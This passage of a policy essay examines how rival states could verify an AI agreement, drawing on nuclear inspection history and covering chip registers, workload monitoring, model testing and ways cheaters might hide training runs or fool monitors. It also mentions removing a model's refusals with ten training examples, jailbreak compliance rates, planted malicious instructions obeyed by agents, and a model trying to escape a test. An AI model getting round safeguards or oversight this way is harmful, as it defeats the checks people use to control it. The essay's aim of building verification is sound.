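President Reagan wanted to use an American method called CORRTEX instead. Scientists lowered an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and they calculated the yield from how fast the cable shortened. The administration said the result would be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth, compared with a factor of 2 for seismic estimates. For a 150-kiloton bomb, that means a likely range of 115 to 195 kilotons instead of 75 to 300.

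CORRTEX was also far more intrusive. The rival's scientists had to work next to the bomb and know exactly where it sat, because an error of one metre could change the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons. The treaty's eventual protocol let the testing state install devices that kept signals unrelated to the yield from reaching the rival's recorders.

In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada, and in September Americans measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Reagan said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective and not intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). But press reports said CORRTEX had measured the Nevada test at 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have put the United States over the limit, while Soviet seismic instruments had measured it at 140. American officials insisted that the test was legal. It may well have been, since a reading of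 160 kilotons is well within the method's margin of error for a bomb under the limit, but the Soviet Union could have said the same about its own tests.

The experiment led to ratification of the treaty in December 1990, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017). But van der Vink and Paine argue that the real obstacle was always political, because the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to keep testing and used doubts about seismology to delay a complete ban. Paine worked for an environmental group that wanted such a ban, but Congress's technical advisers also found in 1988 that seismic methods would be about as accurate as CORRTEX once scientists had calibrated them at the Soviet site. The experiment probably mattered most because it gave both governments a respectable way to end the dispute.

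Seismology also offers a partial way out of the inspector's dilemma, which is to combine several crude measurements. If each method has an uncertainty factor K and their errors are independent, n methods together have a factor of

F = K^(1/√n)

Combining two methods that are each uncertain by a factor of 2 reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.6, and combining three reduces it to about 1.5. An AI institute could likewise combine several weak signs of a large training run instead of demanding one very revealing measurement. This requires the errors to be independent, but a company trying to hide something may falsify several measurements with the same trick.

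### Laboratory exchanges, and why the Chinese one ended

Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the experiment's main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together for two decades, largely to protect Russia's nuclear material from theft. Russia ended most of this work in late 2014, after relations broke down over Ukraine.

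The exchange with China was smaller and much shorter. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) describes it from the American side. Prindle was a project manager at Sandia, one of three American weapons laboratories that took part. The State Department asked for the exchange in 1994. Both sides called it unofficial, but officials supervised it closely. Unlike the Russian programme, it sent no money abroad, and each side was supposed to contribute equally.

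The main project was a demonstration near Beijing, planned for July 1998, of ways to guard and track nuclear material. China provided the vault, the material and the measuring instruments, while the Americans brought sensors, alarms and software. The subject was a good choice because neither country wanted Chinese plutonium stolen, and sharing better alarms would not help anyone build better weapons.

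The Americans proposed that they and Chinese scientists jointly study the seismic waves from mining explosions, so that nobody would mistake the explosions for nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests turned down this apparently harmless proposal because it feared that the data could reveal how powerful its past tests had been.

It had good reason to be careful. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), American visitors to China's nuclear sites in the same period learned about the geology and depth of the test tunnels, and the United States later used this information to estimate the yields of Chinese weapons more precisely. Geological details that are harmless on their own can still help a rival calculate something secret.

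American suspicions ended the exchange. In May 1999 a US House committee under Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen secret information on seven American nuclear warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. The committee also said that the laboratory visits gave China opportunities to target American weapons scientists. China denied stealing anything. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) recounts that the exchange was cancelled in the aftermath.

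Di Capua (1999), in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*, replied that the laboratories had recognised the risk from the start and taken steps to control it, which the committee had not discussed. He worked at one of the laboratories, so he was not neutral. But the committee conceded that the government had never properly weighed the risks of such exchanges against the benefits. The physicist Panofsky, in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, criticised the committee for not attempting to do so either.

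Twin institutes could face the same kind of accusation. If China released a surprisingly good model, some members of Congress would suspect the Chinese staff near Washington, and the institute would find it very hard to prove that nothing had leaked. Its best defence would be that the staff had never had access to anything worth stealing.

### How an information barrier works

An information barrier is equipment or a procedure that gives inspectors the answer to an agreed question and withholds the data behind it. Nuclear scientists developed the idea to check warheads. A warhead's radiation could prove it contains plutonium, but a detailed measurement could also reveal its design. In 2000 American scientists at Los Alamos showed a Russian delegation a device that tested a weapon component for several agreed properties and displayed the results only as lights. Britain and Norway later developed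 a simpler one together. It appears that inspectors have not yet used such a device on real warheads under any arms treaty.

In a simple version, the inspection goes like this:

1. The two sides agree on a question, for example whether a closed container holds at least two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium.
2. They try the device on samples that both sides understand. One has to produce a green light and another a red one.
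3. The host places the container next to the detector.
4. The detector measures the radiation. This record is secret, so it stays inside a shielded box whose only output is the lights.
5. A small computer in the box compares the measurement with the agreed values and turns on the green or the red light.
6. The host cuts the power, which wipes the memory.

The host fears that the box secretly stores or transmits the measurement, while the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to show green whatever is in the container. As a result, neither side will accept a device that the other has built alone.

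Joint design helps because both sides know what every part is for and can leave out parts they don't need. But the host could still tamper with a copy of the device after both sides agree on the design. To check for this, inspectors can ask for several copies, choose one at random to use, and take some of the others home to dismantle. They can't dismantle the one they used, because it may still hold secret data.

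Suppose the host supplies ten copies, and the inspectors use one and dismantle four. The host succeeds in cheating if the inspectors use a rigged copy and don't find another among the four. If it rigs one copy, it has a 10% chance of success and a 40% chance of being caught. If it rigs two, its chance of success rises only to 11%, while its chance of being caught rises to 67%. Rigging more than two makes success less likely. With 100 copies, of which the inspectors dismantle 40, the host's best chance of success is about 1%.

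This works only if experts who dismantle a rigged copy notice the rigging. It also doesn't protect against a flaw in the shared design, which every copy would have. A green light shows only that the contents meet the agreed criteria, so a host that puts a lump of plutonium in the container instead of a warhead would pass the test in the example.

### What makes AI harder

A spy who copies a model's weights can run the model the same day if she has enough chips, whereas one who learns how a missile works still needs a factory, materials and years of testing to build it. The institutes would therefore have to prevent any leak of the weights, a stricter requirement than for missile inspections, where inspectors could pick up a few details without much harm.

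Tests for dangerous abilities pose another problem. To find out whether a model can help with a cyber attack, testers need good examples of attacks and must know how to get the best performance out of the model. The examples and the knowledge would also be useful to someone who wanted to build a model to help with cyber attacks.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, try to work out which subjects are safest to share. The group, led from Oxford, reviewed past cooperation between rivals and picked out four risks that seemed particularly relevant to AI safety:

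- The work could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It could help the rival more than it helps the state that shares it.
- It could expose other secrets, such as the weak points in a country's computer networks.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

They then judged four areas of work against these risks:

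| Area | Example | Main worry | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Confirming how much computing a training run used | Inspectors learn about hardware and security | Easier |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | One side shapes the standard to suit itself | Easier |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | The rival uses it to build stronger AI | Harder |
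| Evaluations | Tests of dangerous abilities | Methods help the rival improve its models | Harder |

These judgements are based on reasoning, not experiment. Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure the benefits of each area, and they don't rule out the harder ones. For instance, they think jointly writing test questions is much less risky than joint testing that gives the rival special access to the model.

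Their conclusion is awkward for twin institutes, whose most obvious job is to test models together. It also concerns research rather than inspection. Two groups of scientists can develop a way to confirm a claim about a data centre without visiting one, but inspectors who use the method have to go inside. Bucknall and colleagues recognise that such visits are risky, and that a rival could build a back door into the method and later fake compliance. They suggest developing the methods in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

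A more useful distinction in the paper is between confirming a claim and discovering new facts. An inspector who checks whether a company trained a model on a particular set of data needs much less freedom than one who has to find out what data it used. The institutes could therefore have each state's own experts search its companies' models for unexpected dangers, while the joint team confirmed that those experts had done the agreed tests and reported the results correctly. The drawback is that each state would depend on its rival's experts to search thoroughly.

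### Can safety knowledge be kept separate?

A sceptic could object that any division between safety and capability knowledge is artificial. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, and it also made chatbots much more useful. As Bucknall and colleagues point out, evaluators found that models solved more problems when told to "think step by step", and some developers then built this into their products. If researchers can't predict which safety discoveries will make models more powerful, government officials deciding what to share can't either.

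This seems right about research, and it is a good reason to keep an oversight institute separate from a joint laboratory. But safety measures can sometimes be shared without giving away secrets. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the bombs. Rules for reporting AI incidents may be similarly safe to share.

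The objection is also weaker for inspections that produce only a yes or no answer. Learning that a rival's training run used less than 10²⁶ FLOP doesn't teach anyone how to train a model. Such answers can still do harm. If the joint team learns that an American model can design a new kind of weapon, China learns that this is possible and may try it too.

Inspectors could also learn a secret by combining many answers that are harmless individually. Suppose a company has used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁸ FLOP, and inspectors may ask whether the figure is above any number they choose. If each question halves the remaining range on a logarithmic scale, ten questions will give them the figure to within about 1%. The agreement would therefore have to fix the questions in advance, limit how often inspectors could repeat them, and change the thresholds rarely.

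### Questions with a yes or a no

A joint team could plausibly receive short answers to questions such as these:

- Did the declared training run stay below the agreed amount of computing?
- Did the company train the model on the data that it declared?
- Did the model score below the agreed danger level on a particular test?
- Did the company finish the agreed tests before it released the model?
- Is the model on sale the same one that the institute tested?

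The technically simplest check is whether the model on sale is the one the institute tested. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint, called a hash, from a model's weights. Changing even one number in the weights produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights. The institute could keep the hash of the model it tested and compare it with the hash of the model on sale. But companies often compress or slightly adjust a model after testing, which would change the hash even if the model behaved the same way. The team would also need proof that the second hash came from the machines that serve customers. Methods for checking training data are much less mature.

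The institutes would need something like an information barrier for AI to run the danger test. The company would load its model onto a sealed computer at its own data centre, and the two institutes would load the test questions. The computer would run the test, mark the answers and report only whether the model had passed. This would hide the questions from the company and the weights and answers from the inspectors.

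Both sides would find this computer much harder to trust than a radiation detector. A detector can use simple electronics that inspectors can check part by part, but a frontier model needs many advanced chips, each with billions of components. China already distrusts American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that there were any. Choosing ordinary commercial machines at random would make it harder to tamper with a particular one, but China would still worry that the manufacturer had built a flaw into all of them.

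A sealed computer can't answer some of the most important questions with a yes or no. Inspectors can't use one to learn whether a company is training another model somewhere they don't know about, why a model tried to escape from a test, or whether an unfamiliar training method is safe.

If a model failed the test, the joint team would know that the model was over the limit but not what it had done, so the team couldn't tell a serious danger from a badly written question. The agreement could let the host state's staff see the full record, have the company fix the problem, and run the sealed test again. If the model kept failing, a few named inspectors from the rival state might be allowed to read selected answers under supervision, much as the Americans at Votkinsk could have a canister opened.

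## Overseeing chips and training runs

A joint team would find it easier to check how much computing a company used to train a model than to check what the model can do. Computing requires chips, which have to be made, shipped, installed and powered. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why governments can regulate computing more easily than data, algorithms or finished models. Large training runs use so much power that outsiders can detect them, governments can stop some buyers from getting advanced chips, and anyone with the right records can count the operations.

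Some laws already depend on training compute. The EU's AI Act gives developers extra duties if they train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 American executive order required companies to report very large training runs, until the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. Both relied on the companies' own figures, and Ansari finds that neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical way to check them. A regulator that can fine companies for lying might accept unverified figures, but a rival government would not.

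### How many chips a forbidden run needs

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the top speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so

chip-days needed = training compute ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400)

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes a hundredth as many chip-days, so 1,000 chips could finish it in 29 days.

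A lower compute limit means many more sites to watch. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If these were split into clusters of 100,000, about 200 clusters could each break a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP within a month. If they were split into clusters of 1,000, about 20,000 could each break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The real numbers are lower because a few very large sites hold most of the chips.

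| Chips in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Most such clusters worldwide | Finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 7 hours | 202 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 3 days | 2,020 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 29 days | 20,200 | Unclear |
| 100 | 79 years | 290 days | 202,000 | Hard below this size |
| 16 | 495 years | 5 years | 1.3 million | Hard |

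The judgements in the last column come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group. They want to halt AI progress, perhaps for decades, so they set their limits low. The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The draft also assumes less precise arithmetic than the table, which makes chips faster, so 16 H100s would reach the upper limit in two years instead of five.

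Twin institutes could set a much higher threshold, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, which would let them concentrate on the biggest sites. A violator with 10,000 chips could still reach that threshold in under ten months.

### A register of chips

The institutes would first need to know which chips exist. Under the draft treaty, each country would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would give the location, type and number of the chips and, where possible, their serial numbers. Each country would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, so an owner could not report chips as broken and secretly use them elsewhere.

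An appendix to the draft estimates that countries would find clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day and those of more than 1,000 by the tenth, but would need two years to find the smallest. The draft's 120-day deadline therefore looks unrealistic. A register could still cover most of the world's AI computing power within days, because the largest sites hold so much of it.

New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could record most new chips before anyone used them. But the most important factories are in Taiwan, where neither institute would have authority. The draft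 suggests copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China is also building its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

Chips already sold are harder to trace. Epoch linked 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in its count to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Some of China's chips arrived illegally. In December 2025 the US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The draft treaty puts the total smuggled into China at between 100,000 and one million H100s.

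A complete Chinese register would have to include those smuggled chips, and American staff would read it. Chinese companies would have a strong reason to leave the chips out unless the United States promised not to use the register to find and punish the smugglers. An American president might struggle to defend that promise, but without it the register would omit the chips that most worry Washington.

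A full register would also reveal the locations of each state's largest data centres to the other's military. To reduce this risk, each state could hand over its register encrypted, with a separate key for each entry. If the inspectors chose entry 137, the host would release that key and let them visit the site. The host could not change an entry after handing over the register, and inspectors would see only the entries for the sites they visited. But they could not compare the whole list with sales records, which is one of the best ways to notice missing chips.

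Officials can confirm a chip's location without a visit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes checks the American government could use on exported chips, and suggests they could later support international agreements. Officials could ask an owner at short notice to send back a particular chip, or time a chip's replies to trusted servers. A signal in optical fibre covers about 2,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that answers a server within that time is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The paper rates the timing method as novel but not invasive, and visits as established but invasive.

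The timing method works only if nobody can impersonate the chip. Each chip would prove its identity with a secret key, and an owner who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think chips would probably need better security before two rival states could rely on the method. Inspectors could already count the chips in person.

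### Visiting the declared sites

In the simplest version, inspectors would visit a data centre, count the chips, compare them with the register and install cameras to show whether any were later removed. They would not need to see code or model weights, but the foreign inspectors would learn something about the site's layout and security.

If there were too many sites to visit, the institutes could choose some at random. Suppose ten of 200 declared sites are breaking the rules and inspectors visit 20. They miss every breach only if all ten offending sites are among the 180 they skip. The chance of that is

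(180 ÷ 200) × (179 ÷ 199) × … × (171 ÷ 191) ≈ 0.34

The inspectors therefore have about a 66% chance of visiting at least one of the offending sites. With 40 visits, the chance rises to 90%.

This again assumes that inspectors recognise a breach when they visit the site. It also assumes that every offending site is on the register, because inspectors pick sites at random from that list.

A cheating government would probably need only one site, in which case 20 visits would have a 10% chance of reaching it. If the forbidden run lasts 29 days and the inspectors make each visit on a random day of the year, their chance of being at the right site during the run is less than 1%. On a visit before or after the run, they would find the right number of chips doing permitted work. Inspectors can count chips to confirm that none have left, but they also need a reliable record of what the chips did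 between visits.

The draft treaty would keep inspectors at declared sites continuously, at least at first. It would also allow up to 20 "challenge" inspections a year in each country at sites that a government found suspicious. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. These searches would be enough to prevent anyone from removing 10,000 chips, but an operator could stop a forbidden training run and delete its records in minutes.

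The draft also makes challenge inspections too easy to block. Its Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the accused state could veto it. Giving each side a quota of inspections, as New START did, would avoid this.

### Watching what the chips do

Training a model and serving it to customers produce different patterns of electricity use and network traffic. During a large training run, the chips stay busy for weeks and constantly exchange large amounts of data. A model that answers customers' questions usually runs on a smaller group of chips, which send out mostly text. The institutes could measure both electricity use and network traffic at each site and compare them with the work the company declared.

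In tests that Ansari reports, software used such measurements to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The software would be less useful in practice than this figure suggests. If ten of 200 sites were cheating, and the software were right 95% of the time about both honest and dishonest sites, it would catch nine or ten of the cheating sites and wrongly accuse about as many honest ones. Inspectors could investigate twenty alarms, but a government might dismiss a correct accusation as another false one. The operators in the tests were also not trying to hide anything, and Ansari found no systematic tests of how well the software recognises training disguised as other work.

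Some work from 2026 begins to deal with deliberate deception. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) is about the electric current drawn by individual chips, a finer signal than a building's power meter provides. It cites recordings from Nvidia H200 chips in which researchers hid episodes of training inside work declared as serving customers. Data like this lets researchers measure how often a monitor detects cheating, as well as how accurately it sorts honest work.

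*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a cluster. Its main attraction for rival states is that they would not have to agree on a processor they both trust. The recording provides raw evidence of how a company used its chips, but inspectors would need another method to tell whether the company's declared work explains the recorded data.

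The institutes could also limit what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Each group could still send text to customers but could not exchange enough data with other groups for a large training run. Inspectors would need to check the cables and network equipment but would not need to see any code. This is one of the more attractive options for twin institutes, since existing equipment would probably need only minor changes. It would not help at a site where the company may train large models.

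A meter inside each chip could be more precise. H100s already have counters that record how many operations they perform, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. One proposed design adds thousands of small security circuits to each chip, each of which lets the chip work only while it has a valid allowance of operations. The circuits would take up less than 1% of the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. By then most of the chips in use when the institutes opened would be obsolete, and metered chips could replace them, but the institutes would not have secure meters in their first years.

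### Checking that the declared run was the real one

A company could tell inspectors that its chips had been training a small medical model when they had really been training something much larger. To check the declaration, the institutes could repeat part of the work:

1. The company saves copies of the model's weights at regular points during the run. It gives the institutes a hash of each copy, so that it can't change the copies later.
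2. After the run, inspectors choose a few stretches at random.
3. A secure computer loads the copy from the start of a stretch, repeats the declared training and compares the result with the next copy.
4. If they match closely enough, the institutes accept the company's account of that stretch.

The test has to accept close matches because the same training can give slightly different results on different chips. A dishonest company might exploit this tolerance, or design code and data that pass the test without representing the real run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting such fakes as an open research problem.

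The secure computer is another problem. It would need an information barrier so that it could process a company's code, data and weights without revealing them to the rival. It would also have to be large, since repeating just 1% of a 10²⁶ FLOP run would take 1,000 chips 29 days. Both states would have to trust this cluster, and Baker and colleagues list building such clusters among the work still to be done.

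Even when the declared run is genuine, the company may have used the remaining chip time for an undeclared one. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a record of its chips' work, inspectors check as much of the record as they can, and the data centre shows that too little time remains for a forbidden run. Over a year, a site with 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days, enough for 12 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, so inspectors must account for at least 92% of the time to rule out one such run. If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, they must account for 99.92%.

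Idle chips and breakdowns could easily account for the remaining 0.08%, so the company would need to prove that idle chips were idle, for example with sealed power meters. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that watching declared chips should remain feasible as the threshold falls, because inspectors would monitor each chip individually. That seems right if each chip has a reliable meter, but an institute that had to estimate chip use from outside would struggle well before the threshold fell to 10²⁴.

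Their last resort is to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot check. This would certainly prevent a forbidden run, but the owner would lose the services those chips provide. Each state would want a clear rule about when the rival could demand a shutdown.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

An engineer who knows about a secret training run can report it without any new technology. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but are unsure how well such programmes would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

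The more people a secret project involves, the more likely it is that someone will report it. Suppose each person has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report that year is 87% with 200 people and 18% with 20. A state could lower these figures by choosing especially loyal people, watching them and threatening their families, but this would probably make the project slower and more expensive.

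The draft treaty would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers and their relatives, cancel any contract that required their silence, and oblige governments to offer them asylum. Asylum would be the most useful of these protections for twin institutes. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret run to the institute near Beijing would have to trust its Chinese staff, who could face pressure from their own government. She might feel safer contacting the other institute from abroad, but her family might still be in China. American engineers would have more legal protection, but they could also go to prison for telling Chinese inspectors about a classified project.

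Under the draft, American and Chinese inspectors would also interview AI researchers in each other's countries, perhaps with an official from the researcher's own country present. The draft estimates that frontier companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, so the institutes could plausibly keep track of many of the important researchers. If several experienced people left for jobs they couldn't describe, inspectors would have reason to look more closely. But an official in the room would discourage honest answers, and inspectors could be wrong about why someone changed jobs.

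Intelligence agencies would keep watching regardless of what the institutes did. They could intercept messages, photograph suspected sites from space and recruit informants, none of which a joint body could properly do to its own members. The agencies' findings would help in choosing which sites to visit. An agency may not want to reveal how it knows about a site, so another advantage of a quota is that a state could use one of its visits without giving a reason.

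### Two reports and a draft treaty

Scher and Thiergart, and a RAND-led team of Baker and colleagues, both set out to show how a government could check on a rival determined to cheat. Neither group thinks the necessary technology is ready, but they differ more on what to do about that.

Scher and Thiergart think that most of the methods they examine need years of research, but that greater physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, if a chip can't securely report its location, an inspector can check in person. They therefore consider an agreement feasible at short notice if governments want it enough.

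Baker and colleagues put more effort into keeping code and model weights secret. They describe six "layers" of checks:

- security features built into the chips;
- devices that record the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure things such as power use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, and that the layers are largely independent, so one could catch what another missed. They find a plausible workaround for every practical problem they identify, but expect that cheaters could evade the first three layers until researchers make substantial progress.

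Twin institutes could use Scher and Thiergart's approach sooner, but it relies on access instead of technology, and access is what rival states are least willing to give. If the institutes opened soon, they would have to rely on visits, cameras and people, and could then reduce their access to sensitive areas as the technology improved. This would be hard to negotiate, because the governments would face the most intrusive inspections at the start, when they trusted each other least.

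The six layers may also be less independent than they look, because a state running a secret project could choose the staff, question anyone who spoke to foreigners, and install equipment that deceived the sensors. Defeating all six layers would still be much harder than defeating any one of them, but multiplying their separate chances of failure would not give the chance that all six fail.

The draft treaty, which Scher also helped to write, turns many of these methods into legal duties. It comes closer to joint governance than most proposals because the United States and China would have equal power on the Executive Council. But they would supervise a single technical body with one director-general, rather than two institutes. Each country could veto the technical body's decisions, and each would run its own verification effort with access to all of the technical body's information. This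 is a sensible answer to distrust, since neither government would have to accept the technical body's conclusion.

Its rules for approving training runs are less sensible. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before it started. Either country could therefore hold up thousands of fairly small projects in the other. The rule suits a treaty meant to stop AI progress, but it would work poorly for institutes that let companies continue development under agreed conditions.

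The draft handles urgent changes better. The director-general could lower a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. Twin institutes could copy this rule to respond to a sudden advance in training without giving an official permanent power over either country's companies.

Military data centres would still be hard to oversee. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites because neither military will give foreign inspectors free access to its computers. A government that wanted to hide a training run would naturally put it at one of these sites. The institutes could exempt small military sites and require power and network measurements at large ones, but even those measurements might reveal more to a rival than the military would want.

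### Hidden sites, cheaper training and changes made afterwards

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, including the draft treaty and both reports, and find that most focus more on chips under inspection than on hidden ones. They expect that as the threshold falls, the search for hidden chips will fail before any other part of a verification system.

One estimate puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need. Epoch's public survey has located the sites of only 15% of the world's frontier chips, although it looked only for large sites and intelligence agencies can presumably do better. A secret site with 100,000 chips would be very hard to hide, but one with 1,000 could look like an ordinary commercial building. The draft treaty suggests inspecting every aluminium smelter, since smelters use enough electricity to disguise a large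 data centre, but there is no equally short list of buildings that could hold 1,000 chips.

Better algorithms would make smaller hidden sites more dangerous. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and a cheat could train it in a month with 1,000 chips instead of 100,000. The institutes would have to keep lowering their threshold just to cover models of the same ability.

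The draft's solution is to restrict research on more efficient training as well. That would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and probably less effective, since a few researchers can work on an algorithm without a large data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) looks at how to check such rules, and acknowledges that even if declared chips are monitored, research could still advance in secret data centres, and a government could then use the results to train models there.

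A cheat could also spread one run across many sites. For example, 100,000 chips could be split among twenty sites of 5,000, each too small for satellites to detect reliably. The sites would have to exchange a lot of data, which slows training and gives inspectors something to look for. But researchers are getting better at training over slow connections, so a rule that ignored small sites would become easier to evade. The institutes could count linked sites as one cluster, but they would need network records to know which sites were linked.

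Some dangerous changes to a model happen after its main training and need relatively little computing. The draft treaty would ban further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of its limit for a new one. Reaching that threshold would take 1,000 chips about three days, and removing a model's safeguards can take far less computing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's refusals by training it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

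Developers also improve models by having them attempt many problems and training them on the successful answers. Power and network measurements may not distinguish generating these attempts from answering customers. A model whose original training run passed every check could therefore behave quite differently by release, and inspectors would have to test the model itself to find out.

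## Overseeing model tests and incident reports

Rival states should find it easier to agree on testing models and reporting their accidents than on limiting computing, because testing and reporting don't require a company to stop developing anything.

Model tests and incident reports are already on the US and Chinese governments' agenda. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected the two governments to set up the incident channel and exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Gilad Abiri suggests in Caixin (2026) that they go further and discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

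### One test, run twice

Each institute could test its own country's models, with the other repeating part of the work:

1. The two institutes agree on the tasks, the tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets and how to mark its answers.
2. The company gives the home institute access to the finished model a few weeks before release.
3. The home institute runs every task and sends the other institute a hash of the results.
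4. The other institute picks a tenth of the tasks at random and repeats them over a supervised connection.
5. The home institute reveals its results for those tasks, and the two compare.

The home institute has to commit to its results before it knows which ones its rival will check. Suppose there are 200 tasks and it has falsified the results of 40. A random check of 20 tasks would include at least one of the false results 99% of the time. If it had falsified only four, the figure would be 35%, so false results on a few very dangerous tasks could easily go undetected. The institutes should therefore repeat all the most dangerous tasks and sample the rest.

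A mismatch wouldn't prove that anyone had cheated, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

### Why honest results can differ

If a model has a 10% chance of completing a particular hacking task on each attempt, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 99.5% chance in 50. If one institute gives the model a single attempt and the other gives it 50, the first could honestly report that the model rarely completes the task while the second reports that it nearly always does.

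Chance matters too. If a model's true success rate is p and the institute gives it n separate questions, the score will usually fall within this distance of p:

margin ≈ 2 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If a model's true rate is 30%, a test of 100 questions has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Two institutes that each wrote their own 100 questions could therefore get 30% and 40% from the same model. With 1,000 questions, the margin falls to about 3 points. Using the same questions also helps, because the difficulty of the questions then affects both institutes' results equally.

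Friendly governments have been working on these problems since 2024, when the United States convened what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta had published. In early 2025 a larger group tested two published models in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese, with more than 6,000 translated prompts. Another AI model graded the answers, and people checked its grades. A third exercise, also in 2025, covered agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and included tests of fraud and cyber attacks.

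The exercises were meant mainly to improve the tests, not to rank the models. The language exercise is the most useful for twin institutes because it found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. Each institute would therefore need to test every model in both English and Chinese.

The United States and China could start the same way, by both testing one published model from each country. Neither would have to reveal an unreleased model, and both would learn whether their staff can get the same results. If they can't do that with models anyone can download, there is little point in negotiating access to unreleased ones.

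### Open models and closed ones

The United States can already test many Chinese models without asking for permission. In September 2025 CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It downloaded the models' weights and ran them on its own machines.

CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions that testers had planted in their work.

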